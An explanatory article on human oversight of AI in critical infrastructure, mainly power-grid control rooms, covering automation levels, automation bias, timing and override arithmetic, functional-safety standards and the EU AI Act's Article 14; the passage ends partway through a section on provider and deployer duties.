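# Human Oversight of AI in Critical Infrastructure: How It Differs Between Energy and Other Sectors

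## What human oversight means in a control room

Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure is the work people do to direct, check and, where necessary, stop software that helps to run essential services. A 2022 European Union directive lists eleven critical sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water, banking and digital networks. Companies in several of these sectors use AI to monitor equipment, predict faults and recommend actions, and for some tasks they let it act directly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as an activity in which an organisation deliberately assigns particular people to monitor a system and to intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Simply working near the system does not meet this definition. Under the same definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less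 likely and less severe.

### The grid control room

A transmission system operator is the organisation that runs a high-voltage grid and keeps it stable. Its control room staff work around the clock to keep generation equal to consumption, which holds the frequency near 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. They keep the current on every line below the level that would overheat the conductor, and they arrange the network so that the loss of any one line or power station does not overload the rest. When supply fails, they restore it. They monitor and control the grid through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.

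Much of this work was automated long before machine learning. Governors adjust the steam or water that reaches a turbine as its speed changes. Protective relays measure current and open a circuit breaker when they detect a short circuit. A central program, automatic generation control, sends power stations new output targets every few seconds, and other relays disconnect blocks of customers if the frequency falls too far. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) quotes a 1975 conference paper that used electric power networks as its example of a highly automated system that still needed people for supervision, adjustment and maintenance.

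Congestion has proved harder to automate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the grid operators TenneT and RTE, describes how engineers deal with congested lines using their expertise, live and forecast data, and simulation. They have few automated tools to suggest a remedy, so they search by hand, trying options they think of from experience. AI recommendations are meant to fill this gap.

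### One overloaded line, four forms of oversight

Suppose a storm knocks out a power line. The power it carried shifts to a parallel line, which now carries more than its rating. The conductor heats up and sags towards the ground, and if the overload lasts, a relay may disconnect that line too and push its load on to the next. Electricity divides among all the available paths according to their impedance (roughly, how strongly each path resists the flow), so an operator can't send it down a chosen wire. To reroute power, the operator has to change the paths, for instance by opening a breaker that splits a substation in two, or change what enters them, by having one power station generate more and another less. An AI tool on the operator's screen recommends splitting a particular substation and shows the loading it predicts on each nearby line afterwards.

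Under approval before action, which engineers often call human-in-the-loop, the software does nothing until the operator agrees. She can run her own simulation, ask a colleague, or refuse. If she is busy on the telephone, the action is delayed and the line stays overloaded. Under supervision with override, or human-on-the-loop, the software opens the breaker by itself while she watches, and she can halt the operation or close the breaker again. If she is not paying attention, the action goes through unchecked. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, regard the distinction between approval and supervision as the crucial one, because only approval makes a person's agreement part of the decision.

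A company can also set limits on the software weeks or months in advance, an arrangement often called human-in-command. Its planning engineers decide which substations the software may switch, how many breakers it may open in an hour, and when it must hand a case to the operator. On the afternoon of the storm, nobody needs to act unless the case crosses one of those limits. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve this arrangement mainly for crisis management and disaster recovery, where trade-offs call for political, legal and ethical accountability. They list full automation as a separate mode, suited to jobs such as balancing load within milliseconds.

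That separation is hard to maintain, because even systems classed as fully automated run within predefined safety constraints that somebody had to write. For example, a relay trips at a threshold an engineer chose, even though nobody watches it trip. "No human in the loop" usually means that a person made the decision earlier, often someone other than the person on shift.

Gaube and colleagues include review after the fact, which is not among Sharma and Pursiainen's modes. They describe a real-time layer, in which somebody can stop or correct a single output; a systemic layer, in which developers and others study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it; and a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. Engineers reading a month of logged switching on our imaginary grid might find that the tool performs badly whenever one substation's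 measurements are missing. They could then change the model or narrow its limits. These changes would come too late for a line that is overloaded today, so review is enough on its own only where a first mistake is tolerable.

The four forms can operate side by side in one control room. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes according to the task, with supervision for steady running and predictive maintenance, and approval for restoring service after a failure. Their criteria for choosing a mode include the task's complexity, the consequences of error and the required response time.

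### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known source for the idea that automation comes in degrees is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It focused on supervisory control, in which a person gives intermittent instructions to a machine that can manage by itself for short periods. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels of automation were a response to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table lists the ten levels in the short form that later writers generally use, along with what each leaves for the person to do.

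| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The whole task |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approval before action |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Supervision with override |
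| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reversal, if the action is reversible |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Asking, and reviewing the answer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should | Review of whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Limits set before it started |

A decision-support tool, which recommends actions but does not carry them out, sits at levels 2 to 4. Moving from level 5 to level 6 can require little more than adding a timer to the software, but it changes the person's role from approving actions to supervising them. The value of the veto at level 6 depends on whether the timer gives a person enough time to think.

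A single scale of automation is poorly suited to describing a tool that does extensive analysis but takes no action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high.

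Grid control has a tool for every stage. Telemetry automates information acquisition by collecting measurements from substations every few seconds. At the analysis stage, contingency analysis simulates the loss of each line in turn and lists the overloads that would follow. GridOptions supports the decision stage, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission system operator's control room. Its optimisation method searches for several good but different solutions, and the tool presents evidence for and against each, so the operator compares options instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. This is roughly level 3 on the ten-level scale. At the action stage, a switching program can open and close a series of breakers in the right order once an operator has chosen the sequence. Unlike these tools, a protective relay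 carries out all four stages by itself.

Human approval at the decision stage can also miss errors from earlier stages. The operator who approves the substation split relies on measurements that one program gathered and a forecast that another calculated. If either is wrong, she will not catch the error unless she has some independent view of the grid. A system can therefore require human approval for every action and still be highly automated in the stages before approval.

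In control room design, these levels and stages are much more reliable for describing what a machine does than for predicting how well its operator will perform. Sheridan's book records the complaint that the 1978 levels gave designers no guidance, and he replies there that the original report was never intended to give any. Parasuraman and colleagues did offer their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate, with the effects on human performance as the main criterion. But the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning concede to a fellow critic that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions and real-life observations frustratingly diverge.

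### When oversight is meaningful

Naming a form of oversight does not show that the overseer can exercise it. Gaube and colleagues argue that intervention depends on understanding enough to recognise that action is needed and having enough control to carry it out. They add organisational needs such as time, resources and clear responsibilities. In a control room, the overseer therefore needs information, time, competence, authority and a working means to intervene. The EU AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, also lists competence and authority.

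Each condition can fail while the others hold. The operator may see the predicted loadings but have no sign that the data behind them are ten minutes old. She may have good data but too little time to read them. A new recruit may have both but not know what splitting that substation does to the voltage in the next valley. A lack of authority is harder to notice, for example when company rules allow an operator to reject a recommendation but managers ask for a written justification every time she does. The stop command may travel over the same communication link that the storm has cut.

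Gaube and colleagues use the term "illusion of human control" for cases where people remain responsible but cannot prevent harm. This may be worse than openly having no oversight, because the designers of the rest of the system may rely on a safeguard that does not exist. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of success, each harder to achieve than the last. In a handover, people take control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they notice a bad output while the system appears to be working. In synergy, they rely on the system when it is right and correct it when it is wrong, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone. Many claims for human oversight assume at least error detection when the arrangements would support a handover at best.

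### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an operator to approve a split that overloads a neighbouring line, or to miss an overload because no recommendation appeared. Loss of skill happens more slowly, as people who no longer do a task become worse at it and their successors may never learn it. Bainbridge was the first to fully describe the underlying problem, drawing on her work on process plants and flight decks, and experiments have since measured how operators behave with automated advice.

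Bainbridge starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automation makes both duties harder. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually happens when something is already wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. The operator may also not know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm has had no time to do this.

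Monitoring is also hard for people. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. A written log does not solve the problem, because operators can copy down numbers without taking them in. Her deepest objection is that when a company gives decisions to a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the human monitor has no basis for deciding which of them to accept. She called this an impossible task. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, and even that requires the computer to work by methods and at a pace that a person can follow. GridOptions, which presents evidence for and against each option, is one attempt to meet that requirement.

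The opposite failure also occurs. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also reports a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their work. Her main remedy is training, which is expensive. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

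### Two questions across sectors

Operators outside the electricity sector face the same difficulties. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter in a US National Research Council report, found the same kind of job in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail and the monitoring of hospital patients. In all of them, operators had to absorb a lot of information quickly, and their decisions could have very serious consequences. More recently, Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared decisions in railways, air traffic and electricity. They found that the character of the decisions and the criteria for judging them were significantly similar, especially between rail and air, but that the impacts were largely specific to each domain.

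Those findings have conflicting implications for oversight requirements. One set of requirements might serve a grid, a railway and a water works if the supervisor's job is much the same everywhere. But if the damage differs in kind and in speed, the same requirements could be too strict in one place and useless in another. This leaves open how the degree and timing of human intervention should vary between sectors and between tasks within a sector, and whether the standards must vary with them.

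## How the time available limits what a person can do

An operator prevents harm only if she finishes intervening before the harm occurs. She must notice that something is wrong, work out the cause, choose a response and carry it out. Useful intervention therefore has to pass a time test:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to execute < time to harm

Time to harm is the time between a fault or wrong action and the damage it causes if nobody intervenes. Execution includes the time the equipment needs to respond, which can be longer than all the human steps combined.

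In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define a decision's Last Time To Decide as the deadline minus the lead time of the chosen action. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes. If the operator plans to raise the output of a power station that needs ten minutes to respond, she must decide within five minutes. If she can instead open a breaker in one minute, she has 14. Slower remedies become unavailable as she deliberates, and those that remain near the deadline tend to be drastic, such as disconnecting customers.

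The form of oversight affects when the available time starts. Under approval before action, it starts with the fault, which usually triggers an alarm. Under supervision with override, it starts when the software takes a wrong action, which may not trigger an alarm, so detection can use up most of the time. In both cases, a designer should compare the time a slow operator needs with the time a fast fault allows, rather than rely on averages. If the steps take 11 minutes on average and the equipment tolerates 12, many interventions will still be late.

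### From milliseconds to hours

The table gives orders of magnitude for tasks on the grid and in other sectors. The entries for relays, restoration and gas are rough engineering values that vary with the equipment.

| Task | Time usually available | Human role that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short circuit on a transmission line | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Setting the relay beforehand, reviewing its operation afterwards |
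| Stopping a fall in grid frequency | Seconds | Setting reserves and load-shedding thresholds beforehand |
| Relieving an overloaded line | Minutes | Approval or supervision, depending on how long the line tolerates the overload |
| Avoiding congestion forecast for later in the day | Hours | Approval, with time for simulation |
| Restoring supply after a blackout | Hours, sometimes days | Approval of each step |
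| Covering a supply shortfall in a gas network | Often hours | Approval |
| Stopping a train before an obstruction | Seconds | The driver's own action, backed by automatic braking |
| Rescheduling trains after a disruption | Minutes to a few hours | Approval or supervision |
| Keeping two aircraft apart | Minutes, then seconds | A controller's instruction, then action on board |
| Splitting or merging airspace sectors | Minutes to two hours | Approval |

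In electricity, the time available to act ranges from about a tenth of a second to many hours, a ratio of more than 100,000. Response times for an overloaded power line and a disrupted railway timetable differ far less, since people handle both in minutes. On timing alone, "energy" is too broad a category for an oversight rule, but a rule for tasks that allow minutes for a response could cover parts of several sectors.

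The entries with longer times mostly concern planning. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that GridOptions, the decision-support tool in TenneT's control room, recommends remedies for congestion within a 24-hour forecast horizon. Mussi and colleagues write that air traffic supervisors plan some changes to airspace sectors one to two hours ahead, for example when the military will close some airspace, and make others within minutes, such as when a controller falls ill. In rail, an accident requires decisions within minutes, while dispatchers may have a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction.

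The gas stored in a network's pipes gives operators time to respond to a shortfall, because pressure can fall some way before customers lose supply. If the usable store is 30 million cubic metres and outflow exceeds inflow by 3 million cubic metres an hour, operators have ten hours. A ruptured pipe may leave no time to act, because escaping gas can ignite immediately.

The fastest tasks in rail and aviation allow little comparable spare time. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at one metre per second squared needs about 44 seconds and almost a kilometre to stop. If somebody in a control room took ten seconds to approve the braking, the train would travel another 440 metres. Two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute. If they start 35 miles apart, they are five miles apart after two minutes and would meet 20 seconds later. A controller can act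 during those two minutes but would hardly have time to in the last 20 seconds. These speeds and distances are illustrative.

### A fall in frequency

The next calculation is also illustrative. When a grid suddenly loses generation, the spinning machines still connected to it give up some of their kinetic energy to cover the shortfall, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is

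f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power, and S is the total rated power of the system. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the stored kinetic energy could supply the full rated power. *Pan-European System Needs*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, explains that the frequency falls faster when the imbalance is larger relative to the size of the system, and more slowly when there is more stored energy.

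If a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds loses 5% of its supply, its frequency falls at 50 × 0.05 / (2 × 4), or about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in 3.2 seconds. At 49 Hz, relays in continental Europe start disconnecting customers, according to ENTSO-E's *Investigation on Default Frequency Support Settings of New Flexibilities in CE* (2024). With H = 2 seconds, the rate doubles and the time falls to 1.6 seconds.

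This is much less time than the full store of energy would last, because the grid has to stay within a narrow frequency band and can't use most of that energy. At H = 4 seconds, the full store could cover a 5% shortfall for 80 seconds. But kinetic energy varies with the square of speed, so a fall from 50 to 49 Hz releases only about 4% of it.

In a real grid, automatic reserves inject power and the load itself shrinks as frequency drops, according to ENTSO-E's *Requirements for minimum inertia in the Nordic power system* (2025). When a 1,000 MW power source failed in Switzerland, ENTSO-E measured a fall of 10 to 15 thousandths of a hertz per second. At that rate the frequency would have taken more than a minute to lose a full hertz, and it fell by only 0.04 Hz in total. In the same recording, the response at a measuring point in Turkey lagged by about four seconds, a delay that a single formula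 leaves out.

Large disturbances on the European grid come closer to the example. In a separate study of frequency stability, ENTSO-E found that in recent serious events, the frequency changed by 0.5 to 1 Hz per second when the imbalance was 20%. The formula gives 1.25 Hz per second for that imbalance at H = 4 seconds, so the example is somewhat pessimistic. ENTSO-E also estimated that power stations and protection devices could then handle at most 1 Hz per second, although market simulations suggested they would need to handle 2 Hz per second in the future. At 2 Hz per second, the frequency would fall from 50 to 49 Hz in half a second.

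None of these corrections gives an operator enough time to make a decision. Even if automatic reserves stretched the 3.2 seconds to 16, the operator would have to read the alarms, establish what had failed and order a response within that time. People decide beforehand how much reserve to hold and which customers to disconnect first. They also help restore balance afterwards, which the *RoCoF Alternative Solutions Project Phase 2 Report* from EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, places in the "seconds and minutes" after an event.

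The time available is also shrinking. Solar and wind plants do not supply inertia as large rotating generators do, and ENTSO-E's *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021) projects a steady decline in stored energy from 2025 to 2040. This affects smaller grids sooner, and *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs* (2020), from the North American reliability organisation NERC, names Texas and Quebec. It proposes injecting energy faster, which means automating more of the action stage.

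### An overloaded line

People have a better chance of acting in time when the problem is congestion. In the storm example, the parallel line now carries too much power, but its emergency rating might allow the overload for 15 minutes. If the operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, three to check the measurements and find the cause, four to compare remedies by simulation, and three to carry out the switching and confirm the result, the response takes 11 minutes. That leaves four minutes to spare, so approval before action passes the time test. These figures are again illustrative.

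If each case takes 11 minutes, one operator can handle five such cases an hour, provided they arrive one after another and she does nothing else. If telephone calls and routine switching take half her time, she can handle two. When cases arrive matters even more than their average number, because if two lines overload at the same time, she finishes the second case after 22 minutes, which is seven minutes too late.

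Decisions can often be late even when the average workload is low. A decision will be late if the case arrives within seven minutes of the operator starting the previous one, because it then waits longer than the four spare minutes. If cases arrive independently and at random, averaging two an hour, the chance of another arriving within seven minutes is about 21%. A storm raises that chance because it can damage several lines in a few minutes. A staffing calculation based on decisions per hour would therefore overstate what the operator can do during a storm, when she is most needed.

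An AI recommendation could relieve the pressure by cutting diagnosis and decision from seven minutes to three. Each case would then take seven minutes in total, so she could handle eight an hour, and two simultaneous overloads would take 14 minutes, just inside the limit. But she saves this time only if she accepts much of the tool's analysis. If she repeats the simulation to check the recommendation, she loses most of the saved minutes. Bainbridge found the same difficulty with computer assistance that operators had to check. The time test shows how much time checking takes, but not how much checking is enough.

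### The arithmetic of override

A person with enough time to intervene may still make the outcome worse. Suppose an AI system is wrong 1% of the time, and an operator who reviews each output catches 80% of the errors but wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, the operator would catch 80 of the 100 errors and wrongly reject 495 correct outputs.

| Outcome | AI alone | AI with operator |
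|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that take effect | 100 | 20 |
| Correct outputs that the operator rejects | 0 | 495 |
| Total errors | 100 | 515 |
| Error rate | 1% | About 5.2% |

The operator removes 80 errors but adds 495 by rejecting correct outputs. Correct outputs are so common that wrongly rejecting even a small share of them creates far more errors than she catches. Only 80 of her 575 rejections, about one in seven, are justified. If her managers track that figure, they may well press her to reject less, and she would then also catch fewer real errors.

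Human review of an accurate system can still be useful. The calculation counts a wrong rejection as equal to a wrong action, but in a control room the two can be very different. If the operator rejects a good recommendation to split a substation, the company may have to pay a power station to change its output instead. Accepting a bad one may overload another line and black out a town. In this example, the operator reduces the total harm from errors if a wrong action does more than about 6.2 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If it does 50 times as much, she cuts the total by roughly 70%.

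The ratio can also reverse. Under time pressure, a wrong rejection may be as damaging as a wrong action, because the line stays overloaded while the operator looks for an alternative. The calculation also counts every rejected error as a success, but a rejection succeeds only if she has a better option and enough time to carry it out.

The result also depends on the assumed rates. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, an operator who catches 80% of the AI's errors improves the outcome only if she rejects fewer than about 0.8% of correct outputs. If she rejects 5%, the AI has to be wrong nearly 6% of the time before her review reduces the number of errors. Review therefore helps most when the system is weak or the errors are severe.

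Fixed rates are a simplification. Automation bias could lower her catch rate as the AI improves and errors become rarer. Her mistakes may also coincide with the AI's. If both rely on the same faulty measurement, she may miss nearly every error it causes, even if her average catch rate is 80%. Realistic values can come only from experiments and operating records gathered under conditions close to those of the task.

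### What takes the place of intervention

When people are too slow to intervene, engineers have to build human judgement into the design. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies that engineers cite as TR 5469, addresses this in terms of safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there when a specific hazardous event occurs. The report covers safety functions that use AI and non-AI safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI.

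On the grid, a protective relay can respond to an overload faster than a person can, and it works independently of the AI. If AI software opens the wrong breaker and overloads a line, the relay disconnects the line at a set threshold, whatever caused the overload. A safety check that uses the same model or measurements as the AI can fail along with it.

Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe three designs from a late draft of TR 5469:

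- **Back-up:** A detector switches control from the AI to a simpler non-AI function when conditions become unsafe. The simpler function may perform less well, or may do nothing at all.
- **Supervision:** A separate function confines the AI to a set of safe actions. Engineers can fix the set in advance, or the function can calculate it as conditions change.
- **Redundancy:** Several AI components produce outputs, and a voting mechanism combines them. Designers turn to this, with a safety reserve, when they know neither safe limits nor a usable back-up.

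Supervision looks like the most useful option for congestion. Engineers could let the software open only the breakers on a list, and only after a conventional calculation shows that every line will stay within its rating. This enforces limits set in advance, which planning staff can work out without time pressure.

Redundant AI components provide less assurance if they were all trained on similar data, so Egawa and Mariani list ways to make them differ, including separate teams, training data, sensors and hardware. These measures reduce the chance of a shared mistake, but the action that wins a vote among the components may still be unsafe.

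Conventional safety functions also go wrong. During a British power outage on 9 August 2019, between 350 and 430 MW of small generators disconnected unnecessarily (IEEE Electrification, 2020). Their protection disconnected them when the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second, a threshold too sensitive for a grid with little inertia. The rate in the worked example above is two and a half times that threshold. Nobody could have corrected the settings during the event, so engineers had to revise them beforehand as the grid changed. Often, the only human check on the fastest layer of protection is a review after it has acted.

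TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some forbid it. It describes methods but does not measure how well they work in service. A successor series was in draft in 2026. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives example applications, closed in April.

#### Planned transfer of control

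Some tasks start out fast or routine and later need a person. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification, treats this as a problem to plan for. It describes a transfer of control as one controller releasing the points used to control a system, such as switches or software functions, and another taking them over, possibly with an explicit confirmation.

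Under the specification, a system is controllable if it presents its state to the controller and accepts and carries out instructions that change that state. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The two differ because the controller may be another machine, and because a controllable system may have nobody competent operating it.

A transfer takes time and attention, which the specification lists among its drawbacks. The software may lack information about whether the operator is ready, and she may not know which actions are still under way. In the line example, adding a five-minute handover to her 11 minutes would bring the total to 16, one minute more than the line allows. The software would therefore have to call her before the overload began, based on a forecast. A provision that the human takes over if the AI fails can't be relied on unless somebody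 has calculated this lead time.

The plan also needs a default for when the transfer fails. TS 8200 uses the term "out-of-control state" for when a system can no longer receive or execute feasible instructions, and lists interrupted communication as one cause. Engineers must decide in advance whether the software will then stop switching, keep following its last instructions or hand over to a local controller.

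### Reversibility and safe states

Stopping is a good default only where it is safe. A train can usually stop. This delays passengers and may be dangerous if the train is in a tunnel or filling with smoke, but for most faults it gives people time to think. Such a safe state extends the time to harm, so an engineer can give an automatic system the authority to brake first and leave the diagnosis to a person.

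A power grid has no safe equivalent of a stop command. Switching it off protects conductors and transformers but cuts power to hospitals, water pumps and railway signals. Restarting it takes hours, because most power stations need an outside electricity supply to start and operators must reconnect customers in steps small enough to keep the frequency stable. The closest alternative is load shedding, which stops a collapse by disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest. Somebody has to decide in advance which customers will lose power.

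Whether disconnection is a safe state depends partly on whether one considers harm to a single piece of equipment or to the whole grid. TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it classes uncertain states as unsafe. A blackout does not meet that definition. Disconnection can be the safe state for a transformer if only the risk to the transformer is considered. For the whole grid, the safe state is normal operation, which people and machines have to keep working to maintain.

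Other sectors fall in between, with safe states that protect against only some harms and for a limited time. Closing a valve may make a leaking gas pipe safe, but customers lose heating, and engineers may have to check appliances before restoring the supply. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but a controller can gain time by keeping it in a holding pattern for as long as its fuel lasts.

The time available especially limits the design of the fallback. Doing nothing is a sensible fallback for software that proposes an optional improvement, such as a cheaper way to run an uncongested grid. But when a line is already overloaded, doing nothing lets the harm continue, so the fallback must be an action that somebody has designed and tested.

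Reversibility matters most for supervision with override, because the operator often acts after the machine. If the software splits a substation wrongly, the operator may be able to reclose the breaker in seconds, as long as conditions on the two sides still match closely enough. But reclosing it does not reconnect a neighbouring line that has disconnected in the meantime. ISO/IEC warn about irreversible side effects of this kind and give material processing and manufacturing as examples. Because an override that reverses a switch position may leave most of the damage in place, the time test should end when the consequences become irreversible, which can be well before anybody sees harm.

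### Two published schemes

Two recent schemes try to match forms of oversight to infrastructure tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen supplement their oversight modes with a map that lists each sector's typical robots, weaknesses and suitable modes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues offer a framework from AI4REALNET, a European research project on grids, railways and air traffic. It is fair to apply the time test to both schemes because each includes response time or situational demands among its criteria for choosing a mode.

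In their first table, Sharma and Pursiainen assign levels of human control that suit the time available for both fast and slow grid tasks. They assign the prevention of cascading electrical failures to full automation because people are physically too slow, provided that the design assures functional safety. They choose human approval for restoring service because the work usually allows time for a decision. Their recommendations for spacecraft also fit the time available. When communication delays rule out prompt intervention, they recommend automation or supervision for routine operation and leave mission-level choices to people.

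The sector map is harder to apply to a control room because its energy row covers drones, boats and mobile robots that inspect towers, pipelines, wind farms and undersea equipment. For these, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend supervision or approval, with human-in-command for large outages. If a drone misreads a crack in a tower, somebody may have days to check the photograph, so the recommendation is not a basis for choosing how to oversee software that opens breakers. The row also does not specify whether to use supervision or approval.

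The map has a more serious problem in transport. It assigns supervision to the routine operation of autonomous vehicles, drones and ships, and approval or human-in-command to emergencies. Emergencies are severe enough to justify more human control, but there is often too little time to exercise it. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in the second it might take a remote supervisor to register a warning. A person cannot approve the braking in time, but approval makes sense for decisions after the vehicle has stopped, such as whether to continue, and for slower emergencies at sea. A usable map would have to separate the stages of an emergency.

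The AI4REALNET framework says less about sectors and more about how people and software divide the work. It has three modes:

- **AI-assisted full human control:** The software gathers and analyses information and may suggest decisions, but the operator carries out every action.
- **Joint human-AI decision-making:** Both can observe, decide and act, and each has to know what the other is doing.
- **Full AI-based control:** The operator directs simple functions that run autonomously, and ideally does not need to intervene in them.

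Leyli-abadi and colleagues conclude that no "one-size-fits-all" division of tasks exists, and that designers must reconsider the division for each domain or operating scenario. The time available varies within the electricity sector, which supports this conclusion. But the framework gives no time limits or other thresholds for moving between modes, so two designers could both follow it and choose different modes for the same overloaded line.

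Its fallback provision is also hard to reconcile with the time test. It requires that, if a fault occurs under full AI-based control, the operator can drop to lower levels of automation and intervene in fine detail. Detailed manual control is the slowest way to work, and the loss of skill that Bainbridge described would make it slower still. This may be tolerable for rescheduling trains, but it is too slow for a frequency disturbance, where an automatic back-up would have to hold the grid steady first.

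The framework's one worked case is GridOptions, which offers only the first mode. That mode suits a tool that looks up to 24 hours ahead, because operators have time to compare its plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool to demonstrate reliability, robustness and explainability before anyone explores the more advanced modes, and they note that it still needs measures of its own uncertainty. This caution is reasonable. However, they also say the case demonstrates that the framework is effective and works in any domain. An analysis on paper of one grid tool cannot establish either claim, because it does not test the framework in railways or air traffic, or in the two faster modes.

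Both schemes rest on expert judgement. Sharma and Pursiainen draw on earlier literature, the EU AI Act, ISO standards and crisis management research. Leyli-abadi and colleagues combine systems engineering and psychology with an analysis of decisions in the three domains. Mussi and colleagues, who worked on the same scenarios, held a joint workshop with operators from all three, so the AI4REALNET work is more closely connected to control rooms. Neither scheme is based on a comparison of accidents, overloads, delays or error rates under different forms of oversight. Mussi and colleagues call a human-in-the-loop design essential for preventing critical failures, but they regard the extent to which human oversight is feasible as an open question.

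## Rules that set one oversight duty for every sector

The European Union's AI Act sets a single duty of human oversight for "high-risk" AI in many fields. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control. It is also high-risk if it affects the safety of certain products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, trains and aircraft. In energy, however, the European Commission's draft interpretation of the Act would exclude much of the AI that operators consult before they act from this duty.

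### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 contains the duty, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its text as amended up to July 2026. The article first requires the system, including its screens and controls, to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the system has met the Act's other requirements. A provider (the body that supplies the system) therefore can't substitute oversight for requirements such as accuracy and robustness.

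The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
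- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For the operator with the overloaded line, this would mean knowing that the tool performs badly when one substation's measurements are missing, and recognising such a case on her screen. She would also need to be free to refuse the recommended split and, if the software does its own switching, to have a way to halt it. The stop procedure is the hardest of the five to apply to a grid, because a grid has no safe stop command. If the software halts partway through a switching sequence, the line may stay overloaded and the operator may have to finish the switching herself.

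Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It does not prescribe a form of oversight for infrastructure, such as approval before action or supervision with override. A provider could therefore argue that a person should approve each step taken by software that restores supply after a blackout, while software that responds to a fall in frequency should act within limits set in advance and be reviewed afterwards.

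The argument about frequency software is less secure. Article 14 requires effective oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", which could include a monthly review of a system that runs all year. But the power to override an output "in any particular situation" suggests that a person must be able to intervene in individual decisions. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" may resolve the conflict, since requiring an override that nobody could use in time is hardly appropriate. The article sets no threshold for when a system is too fast for an override to be required.

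Article 14 requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer supplies

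The provider builds some oversight measures into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer (the body that uses the system) to carry out. For example, a provider of grid software might include a display showing the age of each measurement and specify that a qualified operator must review every recommendation.

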